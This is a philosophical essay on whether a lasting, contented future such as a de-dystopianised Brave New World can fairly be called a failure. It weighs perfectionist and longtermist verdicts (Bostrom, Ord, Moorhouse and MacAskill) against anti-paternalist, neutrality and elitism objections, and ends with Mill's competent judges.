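# Anti-Paternalist Objections to Calling a Contented Future a Failure

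## What the verdict of failure says and what its critics object to

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a world state whose citizens are healthy, safe and content, yet many readers finish the novel convinced that this society is a failure. Some philosophers say the same of futures that could really come about. They argue that a society could last for ages and satisfy everyone in it but still be a failure, because its people would not be living well or would achieve little of what they could. A few also place such societies on a numerical scale of value. Critics answer that this is paternalism, or something close to it, because an outsider presumes to know better than contented people how their lives ought to go. Whether the charge is fair depends a good deal on what the outsider does with the verdict.

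In Huxley's London, technicians grow people in bottles, sort them into castes from Alpha down to Epsilon, and condition them to like the work of their caste. A drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. John, whom the Londoners call the Savage, grew up outside this civilization reading Shakespeare, and he finds the place horrible. Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe, tells him that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." Mond concedes that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the films of pure sensation that have replaced it, and that serious art, free science and religion were all given up for the sake of happiness.

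A reader can side with the Savage in *Brave New World* without a theory of the good life. *Claiming the Right to Be Unhappy* (University of St Andrews, 2022) calls the novel's world dystopian and points to its genetic engineering, its severe stratification and its subjugation of people through drugs and conditioning. These are wrongs that rulers do to their subjects. A state that stunts most of its children to get docile workers has wronged them, however cheerful they turn out. The novel is therefore a less clear example than its fame suggests. To isolate the disputed verdict, we have to remove the bottling plants and the police from the story and imagine that people drifted into the same pleasures by themselves. This leaves a contented future, meaning a lasting future whose inhabitants are satisfied with their lives and do not want them changed. Some readers will no longer object. Anyone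 who still calls that future a failure needs to explain what its people are missing.

### Contentment and flourishing

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want under suitable conditions. Objective theorists hold that some activities and relationships are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. A contented population does very well when judged by pleasure or actual desires, so the verdict of failure usually rests on an objective account, though a desire theorist who counts what people would want if they knew more could also reach it.

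Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Flourishing means living well by such a standard. Contentment means only that a person is satisfied with her life and does not want it changed, so she can have either without the other. When Mond exiles the writer Helmholtz Watson, Watson asks for an island with a thoroughly bad climate because he thinks he would write better there. He may well flourish in the Falklands, where Mond sends him, without being comfortable.

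The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes perfectionists who derive the good life from human nature, such as the capacity to reason, from those who start with a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. A theory of human nature must yield plausible results about how to live, and a list needs some explanation of why it includes some goods and not others. Neither approach implies that there is a single best life. A perfectionist can think that many lives are equally good, or that nobody can rank them against each other, and still deny that a life of soma and Electro-magnetic Golf is one of them.

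The Savage suggests that pleasant vices degrade a man. Mond asks from what position they degrade him, and adds that one cannot play one game by the rules of another. The Savage replies with a line from *Troilus and Cressida* that states the perfectionist's claim: "value dwells not in particular will." Their exchange is a small version of the theoretical dispute. If every standard belongs to some game, the Savage is merely playing a different one. But Mond cannot quite mean this, since a chapter earlier he agreed that *Othello* was better than the feelies, without limiting that judgment to the Savage's standards.

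The verdict can also rest on grounds unrelated to how well anyone's life goes. According to the encyclopedia, some people believe that great achievements in art and science have value beyond their effect on human lives. A future without a new *Othello* could then be worse even if nobody in it was worse off. This matters for the charge of paternalism because a person who regrets the lack of new tragedies on these grounds is not claiming to know what is good for the people who never wrote them.

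Autonomy is a person's governing of their own life, and writers disagree about what that involves. Some treat it as a right to decide, which a person keeps even when she uses it badly. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and perfectionist, treats it as something a person has to achieve. Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* that, for Raz, an autonomous person needs both independence from coercion and manipulation and an adequate range of valuable options. A contented society could respect everybody's right to decide and still offer very little worth choosing, so its critics as well as its defenders can appeal to Raz's kind of autonomy.

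### Two definitions of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an essay from a 1971 collection, defined paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action, justified by reasons that refer exclusively to that person's own good. The first of his examples is the law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an entry that he first published in 2002, he broke the idea into three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y when:

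- what X does, or omits to do, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does it without Y's consent;
- X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

Dworkin calls the condition about liberty the trickiest. A father who doubts that one of his children can handle money leaves her share to another child, with instructions to spend it in her interest. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty she has lost. But the father's attitude toward her looks very much like the legislator's toward the motorcyclist.

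Other philosophers take that attitude to be central to paternalism. For Seana Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes her own judgment for another person's, on something that is the other person's to decide, because she thinks her own judgment is better. On Jonathan Quong's similar definition, which Billingham reports, A acts paternalistically when A tries to improve B's good in some situation and does so out of a negative judgment about B's ability to manage it himself. In Quong's example, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a conference paper today, because she expects that he will otherwise give in and watch football. She removes no option and adds a pleasant one. Quong still calls this paternalistic, and thinks it wrong on the face of it, because she treats an adult as someone who cannot be relied on to form and pursue his own idea of a good life.

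The two definitions would lead to different conclusions about a contented future. If a government paid for opera when its citizens were happy with the feelies, it would not interfere with anyone's liberty, leaving aside the taxes. But Quong would object if the government did so because it thought its citizens were poor judges of how to spend an evening.

Suppose a reader of Huxley's novel concludes that the Deltas, one of the lower castes, lead poor lives. She is not being paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because she has interfered with nobody. Quong's and Shiffrin's definitions don't apply either, however little she thinks of the Deltas' competence, because both treat paternalism as a way of acting towards people, and she has not tried to improve anyone's life or taken a decision out of anyone's hands. At worst, her opinion is mistaken or snobbish. If she preached to the Deltas because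 she thought they could not run their own lives, that might well be paternalistic on Quong's definition, even though honest argument takes away no liberty.

### Judging, choosing beforehand and overruling

Judging, choosing beforehand and overruling are three different acts. Judging means holding that one future is worse than another. Choosing beforehand means acting now to prevent the worse future. Overruling people means changing their lives against their wishes when they already live in that future.

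In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the Savage and the Controller, Mond, agree that *Othello* is better than the World State's popular entertainment, but Mond continues to suppress the play. In the novel's epigraph, the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev asks how people might avoid the realization of utopias, which is a question about choosing beforehand. In the story, the time for that choice came after the Nine Years' War, when a frightened population accepted control even of its appetites for the sake of a quiet life.

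In *Brave New World*, the Savage overrules 162 Deltas who are queuing for their soma in a hospital lobby after work. He first pleads with them that it is poison, but they stare at him. "I'll make you be free whether you want to or not," he says, and throws the pill-boxes out of the window. The Deltas attack him, the police spray everyone with soma vapour, and the crowd goes home with a fresh supply. By Dworkin's conditions this is a very pure case of paternalism, except that by then the Savage is acting as much from hatred of the Deltas as from concern for them.

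A person who defends contentment can be as thorough a paternalist as any perfectionist. Mond also overrules people. He could cut the lower castes' working day from seven and a half hours to three or four, but he refuses for the labourers' own sake, because a trial in Ireland led to unrest and more soma use. He also wants to keep the state stable, so the case does not strictly meet Dworkin's "only because" condition.

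Choosing beforehand is harder to classify. People in the distant future do not exist yet, so they have no liberty to interfere with and have neither given nor refused consent. A generation that binds only its own later self is like Odysseus, who told his men to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he ordered once he heard the Sirens. Dworkin counts this as real consent. A generation that binds its descendants cannot claim their consent. It may also have to restrain some of its own members, such as those who want to build Huxley's hatcheries. This resembles what Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism, in which the state restricts one group to protect another, as when it bans the making of cigarettes to protect smokers. He suspects that such measures need stronger reasons than a helmet law, because the people who lose some liberty do not even lose it for their own good.

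A person can judge other people's lives correctly and still lack the standing to act on that judgment. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a commitment to perfectionist ethics creates a presumption in favour of perfectionist politics, which other considerations can defeat, such as the likelihood that a policy would backfire. This presumption explains why critics are uneasy about the verdict of failure even before anyone acts on it. It also explains why the more sophisticated critics grant, for the sake of argument, that the perfectionist is right about what is good, but deny that this would make perfectionist policies legitimate.

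### Neutrality, autonomy and elitism

The objection from liberal neutrality is that nobody should justify political power by claiming that one conception of the good life is better than another. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and defenders of neutrality say that a state that takes sides fails to treat some of its citizens as equals. The principle doesn't apply to private opinions. It most plausibly forbids governments from choosing beforehand, when they steer a society away from a contented future because they judge it a poor way to live. It condemns official overruling for the same reason.

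The objection from autonomy is that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly, and that knowing what would be good for them does not give someone else the right to decide for them. It applies mainly to overruling people who already live in the contented future, since a choice made beforehand overrides no one living in it. Many Kantians treat the objection as absolute, while Dworkin thinks rational people would agree to some restrictions on themselves. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, notes that much of the recent literature starts from anti-paternalism and presents even limited exceptions as controversial.

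The elitism charge is that a perfectionist verdict ranks a minority's tastes or judgment above everyone else's. In Huxley's London, only an outsider and a few unusual Alphas miss *Othello*. The charge is an objection to making the verdict at all, so if it succeeds, there is no verdict left to act on. Some perfectionists have invited this charge. The version of perfectionism that philosophers associate with Nietzsche gives weight only to what a Socrates or a Goethe can achieve. But someone can think that a Delta's life matters as much as Goethe's and regret that the Delta is missing something he could have had. It is not obvious that the charge applies to this view.

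## A free and happy society rated below half of what was possible

Philosophers who study humanity's long-term prospects have tried to say how much a contented society might be missing, and some compare the loss with extinction. In an influential version of this comparison, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. Most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. Bostrom added three other ways for humanity to fail, and a society of satisfied people could fit at least two of them.

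### Stagnation and flawed realization

Bostrom's classification depends on what he calls technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity fails if:

- it dies out before reaching technological maturity (human extinction);
- it survives but never reaches maturity (permanent stagnation);
- it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (flawed realization);
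- it reaches maturity with good prospects, which later developments ruin for ever (subsequent ruination).

Plateauing is a kind of permanent stagnation in which technological progress flattens out, perhaps a little above the present level but far below maturity. Bostrom suggests that a stable global regime might cause this by blocking technological change. Mond's government, which holds back science to keep its citizens happy, is such a regime. Bostrom's concept of stagnation is narrower than the everyday one, since a society could improve its music and manners for a million years and still count as stagnant if its technology stayed the same. A contented society with mature technology would not be stagnant in this sense, but it might be a flawed realization. Bostrom's examples of flawed realization include a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks something else crucial to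 a maximally valuable future.

Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, and the other two classes by normative ones. To tell whether a society has plateaued, we need to know about its technology, such as whether it can colonize space, and whether the halt is permanent, but not how well its people live. Calling a society "dismally" flawed, however, requires judging that it realizes only a small part of the value it could have. An anti-paternalist who objects to outsiders grading other people's lives therefore has a case against the label "flawed realization" but hardly any against "plateau".

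The word "catastrophe" is harder to take as neutral. Bostrom says it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one might prevent a worse one. But he also thinks stagnation would be an enormous loss on the face of it, because a mature civilization could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He treats it as comparable in seriousness to extinction. This is a claim about value that the descriptive definition does not support, so a reader can agree that a society has plateaued and still deny that anything terrible has happened.

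Bostrom also does not think that universal agreement would settle whether a future is good. Even if a fully reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, and everyone agreed on one, he says that humanity could still choose a dismally flawed future that looked like the most desirable of all. He concludes that, since we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should keep our options open and try to become wiser before we settle on anything. On this reasoning, the main problem with a contented future is that it lasts, because a society that will never reconsider its choice cannot find out that it chose badly.

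### A dystopia that most people want

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave the idea a more provocative name in *The Precipice* (2020), "unrecoverable dystopia". He described it as a world in which civilization survives but is stuck for good in a "terrible form, with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, he sorts such worlds by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they live in, but people cannot coordinate to leave it. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want that world and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants want the world they have.

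Ord's examples of desired dystopias include worlds that never recognize some form of injustice, worlds locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. These are weak examples of contented people who are missing out. An unrecognized injustice has victims, who may be unhappy, and machines without feelings cannot be contented. The EA Forum's entry has a clearer case. If everyone forever enjoyed the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, a classical utilitarian might have to count that world as a dystopia, because most of the attainable value would go unrealized. Its inhabitants would live better than almost anyone alive now, so the word "terrible" fits their world only by comparison with something much better.

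Ord grants that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it falls far short of the best possible outcome, but he compares the case to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, yet the parents may have locked in a catastrophic outcome for her.

The comparison is a convincing argument that great losses can be painless, since the child might even grow up cheerful and never learn what she missed. But it also puts humanity in the position of a child. Parents may overrule a six-year-old who would rather not go to school, because she cannot yet judge the matter and because they are responsible for her. Nobody stands in that position toward a civilization of contented adults. Ord's example is about the size of the loss and does not depend on anyone having a parent's authority over humanity, but a reader who accepts the point about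 loss may also accept that authority without noticing. The comparison better fits people who make the choice beforehand, because their descendants do depend on them, as children do, and cannot yet speak for themselves.

### A hundred billion happy people on a scale from 0 to 1

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who write for the research organization Forethought, give the most developed version of the verdict in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. People may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. The society has no castes or soma, and it has not plateaued. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

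Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a reader who thinks the common-sense utopia is about as good as things need to get. She cares that people can live the lives they want, is not "too fussed" about what they choose, and thinks abundance and freedom are basically enough. On this view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing liberalism, the common-sense utopia is at least a mostly-great future, meaning it is worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. They conclude that views this relaxed are probably wrong.

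The scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future scores above 0.5, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, above 0.9. Values between 0 and 1 are defined by comparison with gambles, so a future is worth 0.4 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 60 per cent chance of extinction.

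Such a scale exists only if one's judgments meet the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in their theory of expected utility. The most contentious here is completeness, which requires that of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks a world of monks and a world of explorers cannot be compared rejects this, and for her there may be no such thing as a future worth 0.4. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views cannot be put into numbers. They also say that 0.5 has no special significance. A rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

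A future that scores low on this scale could also be much better than we had reason to expect. In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) gives illustrative figures that he says are close to his own views. They put humanity's chance of surviving this century at better than 80 per cent, and the value of the future if it does at less than a tenth of the best feasible one. At exactly 80 per cent and one tenth, the expected value of the future is 0.08, so a guaranteed contented future worth 0.4 would be five times as valuable.

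Whether a contented future counts as a failure depends on what it is compared with. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines definitions on which a catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, and she suggests 90 per cent or 50 per cent as reasonable cut-offs. The arrival of a lasting contented future worth 0.4 would not be a catastrophe on these definitions, because on MacAskill's figures it would multiply the expected value by five. Critics of contentment are instead comparing that future with the best feasible one, and their talk of catastrophe tends to hide this.

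### What the hundred billion are missing

Moorhouse and MacAskill give many reasons why a free and happy future might score low. The objections from neutrality, autonomy and elitism apply to some of these reasons more than others.

Several of the reasons for the low rating have nothing to do with how the inhabitants live. If each additional good life adds to the value of the world, then a civilization that fills one solar system may be worth very little compared with one that fills many galaxies, because of all the people who never exist. Telling the hundred billion that their society is too small does not criticize their tastes or their competence, and they might well agree and still not care to expand. Other reasons concern victims, such as digital minds that the society might own in vast numbers and treat like any other software. If those minds can suffer, a liberal can object without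 a theory of the good life.

The anti-paternalist is really objecting to what Moorhouse and MacAskill say about well-being. They argue that theories of well-being mostly give the same practical advice today, because money, health and education help people according to all of them. The theories would give conflicting advice to a civilization that can design minds. Such a civilization might fill the future with "happiness machines" that live in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. If well-being consists of an objective list of goods, that future could lose almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future rich in striving, friendship and art might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines. So a hedonist can judge other people's contentment as harshly as any perfectionist.

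Hedonists have a further reason to judge such a society harshly, because the best experiences may be enormously better than good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They reasonably suspect hyperbole, but they also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If minds unlike ours could have far better experiences than Russell's, a society could be wonderfully happy by our standards and still be near the bottom of the range of possible happiness, without its members knowing what they lacked.

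Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people might also engineer their own wants, and their children's, to be very content with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Adults who alter their own wants at least choose to do so, unlike children whose parents select their wants for them. In either case, their satisfaction is poor evidence that their circumstances are good, since they would have reported it whatever the circumstances were.

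In the same passage, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare visions of utopia to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to want more as soon as one has what one wanted. They suggest that if we reached a future that now seems nearly ideal, we would get used to it and see how much it could still improve. Restlessness among the inhabitants would then suggest that their world fell short, but it might fall short even if they stayed content. An anti-paternalist will object that nothing the inhabitants could report would count against the judgment that their world fell short. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the treadmill to cast doubt on our own feeling that utopia is within easy reach, not to test what future people say. But if the inhabitants' reports can't show that a society has not fallen short, its critics need some other kind of evidence that it has.

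They offer some evidence from history. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, and often even the victims did not see these as wrongs. The present would look little better by the standards of many moral traditions. A religious believer sees most people following the wrong faith, an opponent of abortion counts over 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan sees children dying of preventable diseases. If serious flaws that nobody notices are normal, we should expect the future to have them too. This is good evidence that a complacent society may be wronging someone. It is weaker evidence that a society which wrongs nobody may be living badly, because the clearest historical examples, slavery and the subjugation of women, did wrong people.

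### Five factors multiplied together

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may work like a product, so one flaw could remove most of a future's value. For example, if a future gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of several things, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, its value would be those scores multiplied together. A future of happy, free clones would then do badly because of its low score for diversity, however well it did on the rest.

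In their toy model, a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors. Each score is drawn independently at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score for any one factor is 0.5, so the average value of a future is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034, roughly a fourteenth of the 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat here as the best feasible. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures in the model reach half the value of the best.

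A future in this model can also fail even if its average score is high. One that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.2 on the fifth averages 0.76, but its value is only 0.13.

These results depend heavily on multiplying the scores. If we average the same five scores instead, about 69 per cent of futures reach half the value of the one at the 99.9th percentile. The results also depend, though less, on the assumption that the scores are independent. A wise and peaceful society would probably do well on several factors together. If all five scores always moved in step and were still multiplied, about 13 per cent of futures would reach that threshold instead of 1.5 per cent. The model shows how a mostly-great future could be rare among futures that look good, but it cannot show that value really is a product, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim that it does.

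They do offer an analogy in its favour. Someone may have money, friends and interesting work but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression, and her overall well-being may then be closer to an ordinary person's than to that of the most fortunate. This is true to life, but the woman in pain knows that something is wrong and badly wants to be rid of it. She feels the pain spoiling everything else, which is part of why it's plausible that it does. Contented people who lack diversity or great art have no comparable experience. Those lacks may still reduce the value of everything else in their lives in the same way, but the analogy gives us no reason to think so.

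Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more systematically, by elimination. Suppose first that value grows without limit, in proportion to the resources that people put to the best use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A common-sense utopia in a single solar system would score practically nothing. This view implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say seems fanatical.

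One can avoid that result by putting a ceiling on value, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find problems with most ways of doing so. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's share is so small that value within it still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough to reach, the result depends on whether we count good and bad things separately or together. If we count them separately, one star system's worth of bad things is enough to keep the future of a civilization of many galaxies below 0.5. Counting them together makes the view easygoing, but it also implies that a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million of bad, which cancel out, becomes a eutopia when someone adds one happy solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe, and so conclude that most plausible views are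 "fussy".

The easygoing liberal might reply that they have not described her view. She may care about the share of people who get to live as they choose, and adding galaxies does not raise a share that is already close to 100%. Views based on shares or averages have well-known problems, such as rating one satisfied person as highly as a satisfied galaxy. Still, her position may not have to fit any of these ways of adding up value.

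The common-sense utopia scores above half in one calculation in the essay. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who divides her confidence equally among three utilitarian theories. A theory without a ceiling on value gives this utopia 0.0001, and two theories with ceilings each give it 0.8, so the average is just over 0.5. They reject this way of averaging because it assumes that every theory has the same amount at stake between extinction and the best future. On that assumption, when astronomers in the 1920s discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, a person should have cut the weight she gave the theory without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer give that theory more influence. Whether a free and happy society scores above half can therefore depend on a rule for averaging moral theories,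 which is a weak basis for telling anyone that their world has failed.

### A gamble for people who would refuse it

If the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a contented future 0.4, an even chance of the best future or extinction has an expected value of 0.5. That gamble is better than the contented future, as it would be with any chance of success above 40 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction. Since a eutopia is worth at least 0.9, the gamble is worth at least 0.54, which is more than any future that is not mostly great. They write that, if their view is right, we should hope for this gamble rather than a guarantee of many futures that would be truly wonderful in absolute terms. They do not find this intuitively obvious.

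The number 0.4 only summarizes how the contented future compares with gambles, so it gives us no separate reason to accept the result. A person who is sure that the gamble is worse than the contented future rates that future above 0.5, and she has made no mistake in arithmetic. Another person might accept the rating and agree that the gamble is better, but insist that nobody may take it.

Her objection is strong. The gamble has a one-in-two chance of killing everybody. The inhabitants are satisfied and do not want their lives changed, so they would presumably refuse it. An official who took the gamble in secret would stake a hundred billion lives without asking, and a majority that voted for it would stake the lives of the minority. "Paternalism" hardly describes this, because on Dworkin's conditions a paternalist acts only for the good of the person he interferes with. A doctor who forces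 a risky operation on a patient is trying to cure that patient. But much of the value of the best feasible future may lie in the lives of other people, who would exist only if the gamble paid off. Whoever took the gamble would then be risking the inhabitants' lives largely for the sake of others, which needs a stronger defence than paternalism does.

A generation that chooses before the contented society exists risks the lives of its own members, including those who disagree, rather than the lives of the contented. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options of roughly this kind. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of leading to the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. One way of weighing the rival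 moral theories strongly favours caution, another slightly favours caution, and a third strongly favours ambition. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid drawing a strong conclusion.

MacAskill says the series concerns only one part of morality. He does not claim that people should always maximize the good "no matter what means are involved", and he sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. In a footnote to their joint essay, he and Moorhouse also leave out the possibility that people with the right moral view might impose it by force, because they see no reason why such people would be more likely to win. He warns against committing to any particular vision of the future, because we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He wants society to reach a condition he calls viatopia, in which the risk of catastrophe is very low,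 many moral views can flourish and major decisions follow careful reflection. People could live contentedly in a viatopia for a long time, as long as they kept the ability to move on.

The multiplicative model gives a reason for restraint. If autonomy is one of the factors, a regime that continually forced people towards greatness would push that factor close to zero and lose most of the value it sought. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves list an "overbearing, meddling" vigilance about moral error as one way a future could go wrong. This reasoning does not rule out a single, brief intervention that left people free afterwards. Someone who opposes that as well will have to appeal to rights, which the scale does not measure.

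### A billion quiet years

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a revised version of a 2021 paper, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to calling such futures catastrophes in the first place. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism (on which the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future) and transhumanism, which sees value in exploring ways of life beyond the human. They observe that Bostrom's definition puts a future in which nuclear war soon wipes out humanity in the same category as one in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. They say that treating these as morally equivalent is probably unintuitive to many people.

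Bostrom could answer that two things can belong to the same class without being equally bad. On the 0–1 scale, the billion quiet years must score above zero if they are better than extinction. But a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would live 10<sup>18</sup> years in total, while Bostrom's lower bound for the biological life that the accessible universe could support is 10<sup>34</sup> years. If value is proportional to years of good life, the quiet future achieves one part in ten quadrillion of what was possible and scores almost the same as extinction. Cremer and Kemp are right about the implication, at least for total utilitarians.

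Cremer and Kemp also object to who does the classifying. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The researchers cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from the very rich. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in Hélène Landemore's sense: its members hold decision-making power but would be unlikely to be picked in a random draw from the population. They anticipate the reply that scholars only think and write, and point out that these scholars advise governments and that a report by the UN Secretary-General has taken up their ideas.

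The charge is serious, but it does not show that the verdict is false. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that we can't judge whether a view is right by whether it is representative. They conclude that relying exclusively on such a view is dangerous when we are so unsure about morality. They recommend that scholars study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of different kinds of society, and that wider and more deliberative groups judge which risks are worth taking. Their argument is about who should decide, so a democratic assembly could accept all of it, deliberate, and still conclude that a billion years without progress would be a dreadful waste.

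### Better, but nobody's to impose

People often resist the verdict by reasoning backwards from what would follow if it were true. If a contented future were so much worse, they argue, somebody would have a duty, or at least a right, to prevent it against people's wishes. Nobody has such a duty or right, so it cannot be so much worse. In *The no duty no good fallacy*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell criticizes the same pattern of argument in people who say that creating happy lives cannot be good, because then we would all be obliged to have as many children as possible. He replies that, by the same reasoning, saving the lives of dialysis patients could not be good, since nobody is obliged to give up a kidney.

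Chappell argues that a demand can be too great even when its purpose is good. Pregnancy and parenthood are enormously demanding, which explains why nobody has a duty to have children. We don't have to suppose that a happy child would add nothing good to the world. He adds that saying something is good is very different from saying people should be forced to promote it.

His post is about having children, but the point also applies here. The wishes and rights of contented people can explain why no one may gamble with their lives or redesign their society, even if a different society would have been far better. Showing that a different society would not have been better requires an argument about value, such as the easygoing liberal's claim that free and happy lives are already most of what matters.

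One of the critics Chappell had cited replied in the comments that he had not claimed longtermists believe in a duty to have children. He was worried about moralism, meaning moral evaluation of a decision where it is out of place. He described longtermism as a view about collective priorities whose supporters want people to think and act as if having children were a good thing to do. Because moralized views of procreation have served to subordinate women, he thought feminists had reason to be wary. Chappell answered that a truth should not be denied because people have responded to it badly in the past. He agreed that we should think of having children as good, as we do of kidney donation, and still leave the decision entirely to individuals.

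Chappell is right about the logic, but the critic's worry has more force when the subject is a whole society, because a low rating for a possible future is meant to influence what people do now. The kidney comparison also helps less in that case. A kidney's owner gets to decide what happens to it, but nobody owns the choice between a contented future and a more ambitious one while both are still open, and the people who would live in either cannot be asked. Once a contented society exists, its members are in much the same position as the kidney's owner, and on Chappell's own account the decision should then be theirs.

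## Mill's satisfied fool and the charge of elitism

Any rating of a whole future depends partly on someone's judgment of how good the lives in it are. The inhabitants of a contented future may not know what they are missing. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed asking people who have experienced both things being compared. His proposal invites the charge of elitism more openly than anything Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote, because only some people qualify to answer.

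### Push-pin and poetry

Mill was revising the theory of Jeremy Bentham, an earlier English philosopher and reformer, who held that only pleasure is good in itself and that we should produce as much of it as we can. In *The Rationale of Reward*, Bentham wrote that push-pin, a simple children's game, "is of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry" once we put prejudice aside. He observed that everyone can play push-pin, while only a few people enjoy music and poetry. He thought the game innocent and poets deceivers, and he attacked the arbiters of taste for spoiling harmless pleasures. Mill later misquoted him as saying that "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry." The misquotation is milder than the original, but it states Bentham's theory quite well, since he held that the value of a pleasure depends only on how long it lasts and how intense it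 is.

Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to Mill, uses a thought experiment to show what troubled people about Bentham's view. A soul waiting to be born can choose between two lives. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful and cheerful and die at seventy-seven. The other is that of an oyster, whose only experience will be a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn contains a thousand times as much pleasure as a year as the oyster, the two lives contain equal pleasure once the oyster has lived 77,000 years, and Bentham has to recommend any oyster life longer than that. By the same reasoning, a contented future could be better than a brilliant one just because it lasted longer.

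Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He writes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. Mill thinks those who consider the fool happier confuse happiness with contentment. He says a being with low capacities for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying them fully, while one with higher capacities will always find its happiness imperfect.

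On Crisp's reading, Mill is still a hedonist and not a perfectionist, because Mill thinks nothing makes a life better unless the person enjoys it. Mill objects that the fool is missing out on better pleasures than the ones he has.

### How the competent judges decide

Mill's way of finding out which pleasures are better has five steps:

1. Take two pleasures, or two whole "modes of existence".
2. Find people who have experienced both and are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both. Mill later adds that the best judges are in the habit of observing themselves.
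3. Ask which they prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it.
4. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they would choose it even at the cost of more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, then its quality counts for so much that quantity hardly matters.
5. If the judges disagree, accept the majority's view as final.

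Mill says that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would consent to be a fool, even if persuaded that the fool is better satisfied with his lot. He attributes this mainly to a "sense of dignity", which he thinks everyone has in some form.

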